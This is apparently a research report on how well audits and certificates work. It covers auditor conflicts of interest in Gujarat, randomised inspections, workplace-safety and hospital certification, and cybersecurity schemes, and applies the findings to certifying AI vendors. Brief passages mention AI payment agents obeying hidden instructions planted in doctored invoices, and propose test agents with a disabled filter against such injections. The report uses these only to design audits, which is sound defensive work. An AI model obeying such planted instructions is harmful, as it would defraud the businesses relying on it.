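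Gujarat thus kept the cheap half of the package, and it's unclear whether that half works alone. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, covers 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Their air readings did not match those from the regulator's own inspections and automatic monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they don't prove false reporting. Pollution varies from day to day, and the readings may come from different days. Routine back-checks would have explained this kind of discrepancy.

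The idea has spread slowly. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the reform but changed nothing. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and include company-commissioned audits among an auditor's tasks. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that payment creates. In March 2026, the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the scheme, so there are no results yet.

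### Random inspections by governments

Two well-known experiments elsewhere tested government inspection rather than certification, and the inspectors did not depend on the organisations they inspected for business. The experiments are useful here because they show whether an outside visit can change what an organisation does.

California's workplace safety agency picks some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency picked between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

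Underreporting probably doesn't explain the fall in injuries at inspected employers. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so hiding them would have reduced the number of reported injuries more than their cost, but the cost fell by more. The inspectors could impose fines themselves, and California law generally forbids them to give notice of a visit. Management-system auditors, by contrast, agree the date with the client and can't fine anyone.

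In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied road building in 608 Indonesian villages. Officials normally audited about 4% of such projects. In a random group of villages, they announced before construction began that an audit was certain. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the village had claimed. About 28% of spending was missing in villages without the extra audits, and the share was about 8 percentage points lower in villages with them.

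The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked public embarrassment as well as prosecution. The officials seem to have found another way to benefit, because more of their relatives got jobs on the audited projects. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that effort shifts towards whatever the auditor checks, except that here misconduct shifted towards what was harder to catch.

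But random visits aren't always the best use of inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, their later paper on the doubled inspections in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues report that random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits the regulator chose to make. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. A certifier could reasonably do both, making some surprise checks at random so that no client can count on avoiding one, and using the rest on clients that have drawn complaints or had unusual test results.

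### What would carry over to AI auditors

The conflict of interest in Gujarat would carry over most directly to AI certification. An AI vendor picks and pays its certifier, just as Gujarat's plants picked and paid their auditors. Qualifications, periodic approval and rotation did not keep the auditors' reports honest, so a certifier's accreditation doesn't prove that its reports are honest. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market where the audited firm hires the auditor, though they warn that their numbers may not apply to other sectors.

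The 29% figure probably wouldn't carry over to AI certification. Many of Gujarat's auditors charged less than honest work would have cost, and for years the regulator made little use of their reports. A certifier with a valuable reputation has more to lose than these auditors did. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy earned higher fees, and they expect reputation to work better in markets dominated by a few large firms. But they add that recent American history, including the failures of the credit rating agencies, shows that even in such markets reputation isn't enough without oversight.

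Measurement is harder for AI. A back-checker in Gujarat used the same instruments as the auditor and compared the result with a legal limit. Two honest auditors of a management system can disagree about whether a vendor has "adequate" oversight of its agent, so a failed back-check might reflect a difference of opinion. Back-checks would work better on repeatable tests and on facts, such as whether the vendor tested a particular update. Even then, the vendor may have changed its agent in the ten days between the visits, so the scheme would need to store a copy of the version the auditor examined.

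Frequent random assignment would also cost more for AI systems than for factories. Measuring smoke at an unfamiliar factory is routine, but an auditor may need weeks to understand how an AI agent connects to its customers' payment systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. An AI scheme could assign a certifier for a certificate's full three-year term.

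Gujarat's audits and AI certification differ most in what follows a bad report. Gujarat's plants could not legally refuse the audit, and their regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI vendor that dislikes its assigned certifier can usually switch to another scheme, but it could lose a great deal of business by failing if its customers insist on that particular certificate. Gujarat's regulator mainly punished extreme violations, so the worst plants improved and the marginal ones did not. A certificate has a single pass mark, so accurate audits should instead mostly improve vendors just short of it, while the worst vendors may give up and sell to customers who don't ask for a certificate.

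### An experiment that a certification scheme could run

The owner of an AI standard could test these ideas on its own applicants. Suppose it has 200 applicants and five certifiers. It charges every applicant the same price and splits them at random into four groups of 50:

| | No announced back-checks | Announced back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor picks and pays the certifier** | 50 vendors | 50 vendors |
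| **Scheme assigns and pays the certifier** | 50 vendors | 50 vendors |

In the right-hand column, certifiers know that each audit has a 20% chance of an unannounced back-check and that poor results will cost them future work. All five certifiers work in all four groups, so each certifier's results can be compared across groups. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this design separates the effect of assignment and central payment from the effect of back-checks. It also shows whether back-checks and the other changes work better together.

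After the certifiers submit their reports, an independent team repeats one test per vendor in every group, using the stored version of the agent. For an agent that pays invoices, this could be the doctored invoice test with a new batch of invoices. The main outcome is the false-pass rate, the share of vendors that the certifier passed on that test but the independent team fails.

The scheme could add a check that Gujarat's regulator could not easily have made. A few willing vendors would give the auditor a copy of their agent with a known fault, such as a disabled filter against hidden instructions. An auditor who reports that the filter works either didn't check it or lied, so the scheme could identify a bad audit without relying on a second auditor's judgement.

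Detecting a fall in false passes from 29% to 6% takes about 40 vendors in each group under the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). This design has 100 in each group, more than enough for an effect as large as Gujarat's. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 430 in each group, so a small scheme would have to pool several years of applicants.

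Real incidents would be a poor main outcome. If one vendor in ten has a serious incident each year, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 3,200 vendors in each group for a year. It would be more practical to repeat the adversarial tests on every vendor's current agent six months later to see whether the agents had become safer.

These later tests should include vendors that failed or withdrew, just as Duflo and colleagues measured plants that never filed a report. Otherwise a strict certifier could appear to improve its clients when it had only driven the bad ones away. The scheme should also count how many vendors in each group leave for a competing scheme. If many more leave when they can't choose their certifier, a voluntary scheme probably can't sustain the reform unless large customers or a regulator refuse the competing scheme's certificate.

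## Workplace safety, quality and hospital care in certified and uncertified organisations

The researchers in Gujarat could assign auditors at random, but companies normally decide whether to get a certificate. Most studies of certificates therefore compare organisations that chose to get one with organisations that didn't. The most useful of these studies cover factories and hospitals, which keep records of injuries and deaths.

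The best evidence that a certificate prevents harm concerns OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for workplace safety that ISO 45001 has replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) estimate in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that certification cut injuries and illnesses at American workplaces by 20%. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management-system standard, so the result is encouraging for AI certificates. However, a large Danish study found no improvement after certification.

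### Where the 20% comes from

Many earlier studies asked managers whether their certificate had helped. Viswanathan and colleagues instead obtained certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers and matched them with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a certifier's podcast about a 2021 draft of the study, gives the number of certificates as just over 1,300. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to reply. Both sets of records identify individual sites, so a company that certified one plant out of six counts as certified only at that plant.

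Sites that later got certified already had fewer injuries than comparable sites, which is a selection effect. In the draft, each extra injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of certification within two years, and each extra case serious enough to keep someone off work was associated with 36% lower odds.

To estimate the treatment effect, the researchers needed a stand-in for C₀, the rate that certified sites would have had without the certificate. They combined two standard techniques. In propensity-score matching, a statistical model estimates each site's chance of getting certified from facts known beforehand, typically ones like its industry and size. The researcher then pairs certified sites with uncertified ones that had about the same chance. In difference-in-differences, the researcher compares changes over time instead of levels:

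effect = (C_after − C_before) − (U_after − U_before)

Suppose certified sites and their uncertified matches both start with 10 injuries a year. Injuries then fall to 6 at the certified sites and 7.5 at the others. The effect of certification is the difference between the two falls, 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 fewer injuries a year, which is 20% below the uncertified sites' 7.5. Someone who looked only at the certified sites would credit certification with the full 40% fall.

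With this approach, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certified sites had 20% fewer cases overall and 24% fewer cases in which an injured worker had to change jobs or work under restrictions. These estimates are right only if the certified sites would have followed the same trend as their matches without certification.

### What else could explain the fall

A new plant manager who cares about safety might buy machine guards and apply for a certificate in the same year. Matching sites on past records can't detect this, so the estimated effect of certification would include the effect of the guards. The estimate could also be too low if some sites applied after a year with unusually few injuries by chance, because their injuries would tend to rise again afterwards and hide part of a real improvement.

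A change in reporting is harder to rule out, because the injury figures come from the employers. In testimony to Congress, Michaels cites the Bureau's estimate that its survey captures between 40% and 70% of workplace injuries. If certified sites had recorded 70% of their injuries before certification and 56% afterwards, their figures would have fallen by 20% even if the actual number of injuries had not changed. Certification could also raise the figures, since a site with a new safety system may log incidents it used to ignore.

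Severe injuries are the hardest to hide, so a clear fall in them would be the most convincing evidence of improved safety. In the draft, certified sites had an estimated 19% fewer cases with time off work, but according to LRQA the evidence on the most severe cases was imprecise. Underreporting could therefore explain some of the difference. In the California inspection study, by contrast, the cost of injuries fell by more than the number of injuries.

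Employers can also reduce their recorded lost-time injuries by giving injured workers lighter duties instead of time off. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) found signs of this in Alberta, Canada, where a safety certificate can cut an employer's injury insurance premiums by up to 20%. Between 2001 and 2015, certified firms had 14% fewer lost-time injuries than matched uncertified firms, but only 3% fewer disabling injuries, a category that also includes injuries to workers on modified duties. Some of the apparent gain in Alberta therefore probably came from injured workers returning to work sooner. This doesn't seem to explain the American result, because cases involving job transfers or restricted duties fell there by even more than total cases.

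The American estimate is also large compared with what government inspectors achieve. Random inspections cut injuries by 9.4% in California, and Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that a federal inspection cut injuries that led to time off work by about 4%. An auditor who can't fine anyone seems unlikely to achieve several times as much. But certification involves months of preparation and yearly audits, while an inspection may last a day. The true effect in the United States is probably above zero and below 20%.

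### Denmark, Spain and smaller studies

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) followed 805 certified Danish workplaces and 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018, using accident data from a national insurance register. Two years before certification, the risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the workplaces that would get certified than at the uncertified ones. Three years after certification it was 15% lower, almost the same difference. The broader measure, all reportable accidents, didn't improve either.

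Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that either safer workplaces apply for certification or workplaces improve while they prepare for it. The first explanation seems more likely, because few workplaces would have got far with their preparations two years before certification. If preparation took 6 to 18 months, as it typically does for ISO/IEC 27001, its benefits should have widened the gap between certified workplaces and the others. A further 20% fall would have put the certified workplaces about 31% below the others, but the statistical range for the three-year figure extends only to 25%.

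Danish certification may have replaced government inspections that also worked. A 2001 law exempted certified firms from an initial government inspection, and a 2005 revision gave OHSAS 18001 the same status as the Danish standards, according to Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, in *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*. In practice, certifiers took over the inspections unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness. If this was still true in the years Dyreborg and colleagues studied, they compared private audits with government inspections, and finding no difference would mean that the audits worked about as well as the inspections.

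In Spain, certificates are more common in dangerous industries. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2018) used interviews with managers at 5,147 firms. About 45% of building firms reported a certificate, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. Across 51 industries, the share of certified firms rose with the rates of minor accidents (correlation of 0.63) and serious accidents (0.62). This pattern and the American selection effect can both be true, because firms in dangerous industries may be keener on certificates while, within each industry, the safer sites apply. Certified Spanish building firms had fewer minor and serious accidents than uncertified ones, but they were also larger.

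In the Spanish survey, certified firms had 0.59 deaths per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 0.05. These figures are averages of individual firms' rates, so a few deaths at very small firms could explain the whole gap. The share of managers who reported having a certificate also seems too high to be accurate, at 37% of the whole sample and a third of the farms.

Other studies are too small or too simple to settle the question. In *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001*, Ghahramani and Summala (2015) compared three certified Iranian companies with three uncertified ones over 11 years. Injuries fell significantly at only one of the certified companies, from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards. But that company's rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year it was certified. At the other two, yearly rates varied between about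 1 and 9, so a 20% improvement would have been undetectable. Ghahramani and Summala add that staff may have deliberately not recorded some injuries, especially after certification.

*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared 652 pairs of South Korean factories. Safety representatives at certified factories rated their management and colleagues higher on safety, but injuries and deaths didn't differ significantly. That result is weak evidence against the standard, because certified factories averaged 27% fewer injuries (0.24 versus 0.33) and the study was too imprecise to show whether the difference was due to chance.

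Reviews of this research have long been inconclusive. Ghahramani and Summala report that a 2007 systematic review by Robson and colleagues found few studies in which safety management systems reduced injuries. A newer review, *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions* (2024), cites twelve works for the view that standards like OHSAS 18001 improve safety and ten for the view that they make no reliable difference.

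### How certifiers present the result

Certifiers began advertising the American study while it was still a draft. In *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), Bureau Veritas told customers that the research "eliminates all doubt" about the value of these standards. It also suggested that the newer ISO 45001 would bring even greater benefits, which nobody had tested. BSI, another large certifier, called the outcome "astonishing" on its website. The subtitle of its report *Prioritizing people* stretched a result about injuries into the claim that certification is "proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation".

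LRQA was more careful. Its guest, the chair of ISO's committee on workplace safety, explained that the paper was still under peer review and covered only the United States and an older standard. The guest added that smaller Spanish studies had found worse safety records among firms seeking certification. According to Bureau Veritas, the certification data came through the certifiers' association. The injury figures came from the government, so this doesn't discredit the study. But buyers who know the research only from sales material will have heard about the 20% figure and probably not about the Danish research.

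### Quality certificates and hospital accreditation

ISO 9001 is a standard for quality management, not safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined whether it affected workers, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business. According to an earlier version of the paper, sales, jobs and average pay also grew faster at the adopters that survived. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Underreporting of minor injuries would produce this pattern, but so would a small, real improvement in minor injuries only.

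A simpler objection to the business results is that a company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for a certificate, and matching companies on their past doesn't account for their plans. Levine and Toffel seem to have become more cautious about claiming causation. Their earlier abstract described the "effects" of ISO 9001 on employees, while the published one describes how outcomes "change when employers adopt" it.

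Hospital certification is called accreditation, although the accreditor inspects the hospital itself rather than another certifier. To receive payments from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, a hospital needs either private accreditation or an inspection by its state. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using 4.2 million admissions. It adjusted for how ill patients were and for each hospital's size, type and location.

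Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% of those treated at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. After surgery, 2.4% died within 30 days at both. Readmission rates were slightly lower at accredited hospitals for medical patients (22.4% compared with 23.2%) and no different for surgical patients. Patients rated accredited hospitals a little worse, at 3.2 stars compared with 3.4.

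Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. Because they were testing four outcomes, they set a strict significance threshold of 0.0125, which the difference in medical deaths did not meet (p = 0.03). That difference was 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths per 1,000 patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. But it may not have, since three-quarters of the state-inspected hospitals were small rural ones, and adjustments can only partly make up for this. As in Denmark, the comparison hospitals were also inspected, and Lam and colleagues report that these inspections were annual and unannounced.

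The choice of accreditor mattered even less. The death rate among medical patients was 10.1% at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which has more than 80% of the market, and 10.3% at hospitals accredited by a competitor. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared the Joint Commission's hospitals with DNV's on 24 outcomes and found one significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. DNV inspects every year and the Joint Commission every 18 to 36 months, so more frequent visits had no obvious benefit.

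Pellegrini (2019), in a column replying to Lam and colleagues, argued that researchers should measure what accreditation is designed to improve. He cited 170 published articles, of which 79% favoured accreditation or certification. This count is weak evidence, because journals may prefer positive results. Much of the older research also measured procedures that accreditors check, so hospitals could score well by preparing for the inspection. Studies of patients' health are more relevant, and *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, lists 15 with positive results and 5 without. Several of the positive studies compared hospitals with higher and lower compliance, so they don't measure the effect of accreditation itself.

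Inspections can change care at least briefly. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied 1,984 hospitals in the weeks before, during and after a surprise visit from the Joint Commission. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, patients admitted during the week of the visit were less likely to die, and mortality then returned to its usual level. The hospitals could evidently provide better care, but certification didn't make them do so all year.

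The main estimates compare as follows:

| Standard and study | Outcome | Design | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, United States (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Recorded injuries and illnesses | Matching and difference-in-differences | 20% fewer | Employers report their own injuries |
| OHSAS 18001, Denmark (Dyreborg and colleagues) | Severe accidents | Matched groups over time | 14% lower before, 15% lower after | Audits may have replaced inspections |
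| OHSAS 18001, Iran (Ghahramani and Summala) | Recorded injuries | Before and after, six companies | Lower at one of three | Far too small |
| ISO 45001, South Korea (Joo and Baek) | Injuries | Matched pairs, one survey | 27% fewer, not significant | No data from before certification |
| Alberta's safety certificate (McLeod and colleagues) | Lost-time and disabling injuries | Matching and difference-in-differences | 14% and 3% fewer | Lighter duties can hide injuries |
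| ISO 9001, California (Levine and Toffel) | Growth and injuries | Matched groups over time | Faster growth, slightly fewer injuries, same injury costs | Growing firms may be keener to certify |
| Hospital accreditation, United States (Lam and colleagues) | Deaths of medical patients | Adjusted comparison at one time | 10.2% against 10.6% | Comparison hospitals had state inspections |

### Certificates without the practice

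Some of the disappointing results probably come from decoupling, where organisations adopt procedures without changing what they do in practice. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (2022), a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found a small group of certified workplaces that reported many safety procedures but little actual prevention, and describes this as a possible sign of window dressing. Because the data are self-reported, the true number of such workplaces may be higher.

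Research on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, suggests that companies under scrutiny may seek certification to deflect criticism. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe work by Delmas and Montiel (2008) on 3,152 car-industry suppliers in North America. Suppliers that had to report their toxic releases to a public register were more likely to get certified. Under the European Union's similar scheme, certificates were six times as common in the industries with the worst environmental impact. Deflecting criticism depends more on having the certificate than on following the practices it covers. But heavy polluters also have more to gain from a working system, so their interest in certificates doesn't show that their compliance is fake.

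Aravind and Christmann (2011) asked whether the quality of implementation affects the environmental performance of sites certified to ISO 14001. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite their paper among many which stress that results depend largely on how a firm puts the standard into practice, particularly on whether managers and employees take part. A study that averages careful and careless certificate holders could therefore find almost no effect even if the careful ones had improved a good deal.

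In Alberta, certified firms with lower audit scores had more injuries, though most scores were close to 100%. But among firms with up to ten workers, which go through a simpler audit, neither certification nor the score was clearly related to injuries. Buyers will often learn more from a vendor's detailed audit results than from knowing only that it passed.

### Failures that a firm can learn from

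Management-system standards require a firm to record what goes wrong, find the cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. This can only help if the firm notices its failures and can trace them to something it controls. For example, a factory where three people have cut their hands on the same machine can see the injuries and trace them to that machine.

The results by industry fit this explanation. Alberta's certificate had its largest effect in manufacturing, with 25% fewer lost-time injuries. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) studied 1,680 firms in an Ontario programme that rewards safety work with a badge and a rebate. It found no clear effect on lost-time injuries overall. Excluding COVID-19 cases, injuries were 9% and 11% lower in two groups of participants. Manufacturers had the largest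 reductions, from 8% in the first year to 26% in the fourth, as one would expect if firms were gradually learning. Construction firms, whose sites and hazards keep changing, showed no clear improvement, and neither did smaller firms, which have fewer accidents to learn from.

Hospitals find it harder to judge their care by its results. A patient may die at home three weeks after discharge, and even if the hospital hears of it, staff often can't tell whether better care would have helped. Accreditors concentrate on procedures and facilities, which are only loosely connected to any particular death.

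None of these studies tested the explanation directly, and at least one result complicates it. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that 211 certified American manufacturers improved more when their operations were complex and tightly linked, although causes should be harder to trace there. A fairer test would follow several kinds of harm at the same certified firms. Learning from visible failures would be a good explanation if cuts and falls declined but illnesses that take twenty years to appear did not. If both declined equally, there would have to be another cause, such as more spending on safety in general.

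AI vendors learn about some failures more readily than others. When a vendor's agent matches a payment to the wrong invoice, the customer complains, and the vendor can find the cause in its logs. A management system like ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly reduce such errors over several years. An agent that would obey a fraudster's hidden instruction may work normally until the first attack, and the customer may keep quiet about the loss. The vendor then has nothing to learn from unless someone has already tested the agent with simulated attacks.

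## Security incidents in certified and uncertified organisations

Evidence on security certificates is thinner than evidence on workplace safety, although AI vendors' certificates resemble security certificates more closely. Injuries and hospital deaths are usually recorded, but a software company may never notice a break-in to its systems, or may keep quiet about it. Promoters most often quote a figure about Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the UK government. According to ministers, certified organisations make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance than uncertified ones.

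### Five controls and two tiers

Before the Cyber Essentials scheme began in 2014, government analysts studied attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and at least one of five basic controls would have stopped each attack, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post by Anne W for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency. The certificate requires all five controls: firewalls between the organisation's network and the internet, securely configured computers, limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malicious software and prompt installation of security updates.

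For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers an online questionnaire about itself, someone at board level signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. According to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 31,294 organisations got the basic certificate in the year to February 2024, and 9,905 of them also had Plus.

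These requirements are more specific than those of ISO/IEC 27001, under which a firm assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match. An assessor can check in a few minutes whether a laptop has its latest updates, but must use judgement to decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

### The source of the 92%

The reported gap has grown quickly. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to make a claim. The agency's next annual review put the gap at 80%, using claims from 2022. In September 2024, IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, put it at 92% in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024).

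A month later, Clark, then cyber security minister, said in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security, and cited the 92%. Very little data is available to support the figure. Anne W attributes it to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats it with a footnote that leads to counts of certificates and to the NCSC's page about the scheme. That page, *Cyber Essentials*, gives the figure without a source.

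The government doesn't seem to have the data either. According to a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament, it does not hold the number of payouts because the insurance is a commercial arrangement. In December 2025, a member of parliament asked how many organisations that reported cyber incidents had adopted Cyber Essentials beforehand. The minister, Narayan (2025), replied in *Cybercrime* that the government knows which organisations are certified but not whether they reported an incident. He gave the 92% figure as his reason for confidence in the controls.

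Nobody seems to have published how many policyholders and claims there were in each group, how large the firms were, or whether anyone adjusted for how careful they were before they applied for certification. The comparison group is also unclear. DSIT describes it as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. However, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the free policy comes only with certification, goes to UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million that opt in, and can't be renewed without a new certificate. The uncertified firms presumably bought similar cover some other way, and a firm that pays for cyber insurance probably expects to need it more than one that opts in to free cover.

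The free policy also pays for only some of the harm. It covers up to £25,000, and the firm pays the first £1,000. It excludes money stolen through cyber fraud, so if the finance director's agent paid a fraudster's invoice, the loss would probably never appear in these claims. A certified firm with its own larger policy may well claim on that instead.

Chance could explain part of the rise from 60% to 92%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 certified policyholders make 24 claims a year, a rate of 0.08%, and that the comparison group has only 1,000 uncertified firms. If the uncertified firms make 2 claims, the certified rate is 60% lower. If they make 4, it is 80% lower, and if they make 10, it is 92% lower, so eight extra claims would be enough to produce the whole rise. A large improvement in the certificate's effect is a less likely explanation, because the five basic controls stayed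 the same over this period, although the scheme reviews their details every year.

### How selection could produce the gap

Suppose the insurer published everything and the 92% turned out to be accurate. It would still not measure what certification achieves, because careful firms may be more likely to apply. In another invented example, careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 10%, with or without a certificate. If 95% of certified firms are careful, their claim rate is

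0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If only 20% of uncertified firms are careful, their claim rate is

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%

Certified firms make 82% fewer claims, and certification has prevented none of them. The whole gap is a selection effect.

Now suppose that certification halves the risk of every firm that gets it. The certified rate falls to 0.725%, and the gap rises from 82% to 91%. Someone who saw only the insurer's headline figure could hardly tell whether certification had halved the risk or had no effect.

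Careless firms in this example claim ten times as often as careful ones, so selection alone can produce a gap of at most 90%. A gap of 92% requires either a bigger difference between firms or some effect from certification itself. The published figure is therefore compatible with a real benefit, but it is almost no help in estimating the size of that benefit.

Some evidence points to selection. DSIT reports that certificate holders rated how fully they would have adopted each of the five controls without certification, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If the holders were right, certification changed little. They may have rated themselves too generously, though. One large company admitted that without the scheme nobody would have monitored 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life. Selection may also be weaker than in the example, because 35% of holders first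 applied mainly to qualify for government contracts, a motive that doesn't depend on how careful a firm already is.

### What users of the scheme report

For DSIT's evaluation, the consultancy Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It had considered following organisations from before they applied for certification, which would have provided a baseline, but chose the survey because it was faster. It could not match similar organisations across the two groups. It also decided not to estimate certification's effect on successful attacks, because these are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them.

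As a result, most of the findings are opinions. For example, 82% of holders are confident that the controls protect them against common threats. The question closest to actual harm was whether users had noticed fewer incidents since they started using the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers. Only 8% had, while 35% had not and 57% found it too difficult to say. On the day these findings came out, Clark said that organisations which require the certificate from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents".

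St James's Place, a wealth management company, asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. The NCSC reports that security incidents then fell by around 80%. Because the company asked its whole network to certify, this result depends less on which firms volunteered than the insurance figure does. But there was no comparison group, and the NCSC doesn't give the number of incidents. If a bad year prompted the request, incidents would probably have fallen anyway, and the company may have introduced other protections at the same time.

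Other surveys point the opposite way. DSIT cites research by Britain Thinks in which 50% of certificate holders had been the target of an attack in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never held the certificate. Using this difference as evidence against the scheme would be as misleading as presenting the 92% as proof in its favour, because certified organisations may notice more attacks, and organisations that attract attackers have more reason to get certified.

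A better study looks feasible. IASME has a public register of certificates, and British organisations report serious breaches of personal data to the Information Commissioner's Office. A researcher could link these records, match certified firms with similar uncertified ones and compare how their breach rates changed, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with injuries. If 1% of firms report a breach each year, detecting a 30% reduction would take about 15,000 firms in each group for one year, and the scheme has more than enough certified firms. The main difficulty is that certified firms may be more willing to report breaches.

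A randomised experiment would be better still. IASME reports that a government programme helped 311 small organisations in vulnerable sectors get Cyber Essentials Plus for free. A similar programme with more eligible applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then later run the Plus tests on both those chosen and those turned away. A few hundred organisations would be too few to compare insurance claims, but probably enough to show whether certification changed the security controls on their computers.

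### Vulnerabilities stopped on paper

The scheme's other well-known figure is that its controls deal with 99% of vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. It comes from a government-funded study, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), in which Such, Vidler and colleagues drew 200 flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014 and interviewed four small firms about their networks. They then worked out on paper, without testing any real attacks, whether the five controls would stop an attacker from using each flaw.

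Of the 200 flaws, the controls fully mitigated 131 (66%), partly mitigated 61 (31%) and failed to mitigate 8. The 99% figure covers only the flaws relevant to the four firms and counts partial mitigation as success, but DSIT presents it as the result for all 200. In 59 of the 61 partial cases, protection depended on the software's maker releasing an update, so even a firm that installs updates promptly remains exposed until the maker releases one.

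*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues about the same research, gives more careful numbers. Of the 137 flaws that applied to at least one of the firms, the controls dealt fully with 95 and partly with 40. Installing updates was the most useful control. The results assume that firms follow the rules almost perfectly, and Such and colleagues say it remains an open question how closely certified firms follow them.

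The analysis is good evidence that the five controls are worth having against attackers who use ready-made tools to exploit known flaws. It excludes dishonest employees, targeted attacks and social engineering, in which the attacker tricks a person into helping. The controls might do nothing to stop a false invoice, for example, because that fraud does not rely on the kind of software flaw the researchers sampled.

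Assessors might also miss a firm that doesn't follow the rules. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis, notes that attackers broke into prominent British organisations while they held the certificate. The thesis draws on a survey of large organisations, a review of every question and test in the scheme, and an interview with a former assessor. It concludes that neither tier is reliable enough to use as independent assurance, and that both work poorly in large organisations. The weaknesses in the tests are a more serious criticism than the breaches. No certificate prevents every attack, so breaches at certified organisations don't by themselves show that the scheme fails.

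### ISO/IEC 27001, PCI DSS, HITRUST and SOC 2

The evidence on breaches is weaker for the larger schemes. A common sales argument for ISO/IEC 27001 starts from a list of companies that suffered large breaches. PECB, which sells training and certification, found that none of the breached companies it examined held the certificate at the time, and concluded that companies should get certified.

The argument omits how rare the certificate was. By PECB's own figures, about 24,000 companies worldwide held one in 2014, while the United Kingdom alone has more than 5 million businesses. Most breached companies would therefore have had no certificate even if certification had no effect. Large companies are more likely to be certified, so suppose that 5% of companies like those on the list were. If certification had no effect, a list of 20 breached companies would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of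 including no certified ones.

To learn whether certification is associated with fewer breaches, a researcher would have to compare the share of certificate holders among breached companies with the share among similar companies that had no breach. If 5% of each group were certified, there would be no association. If 2% of the breached companies and 5% of the others were certified, there would be one, but the reason could still be that more secure companies are more likely to seek certification.

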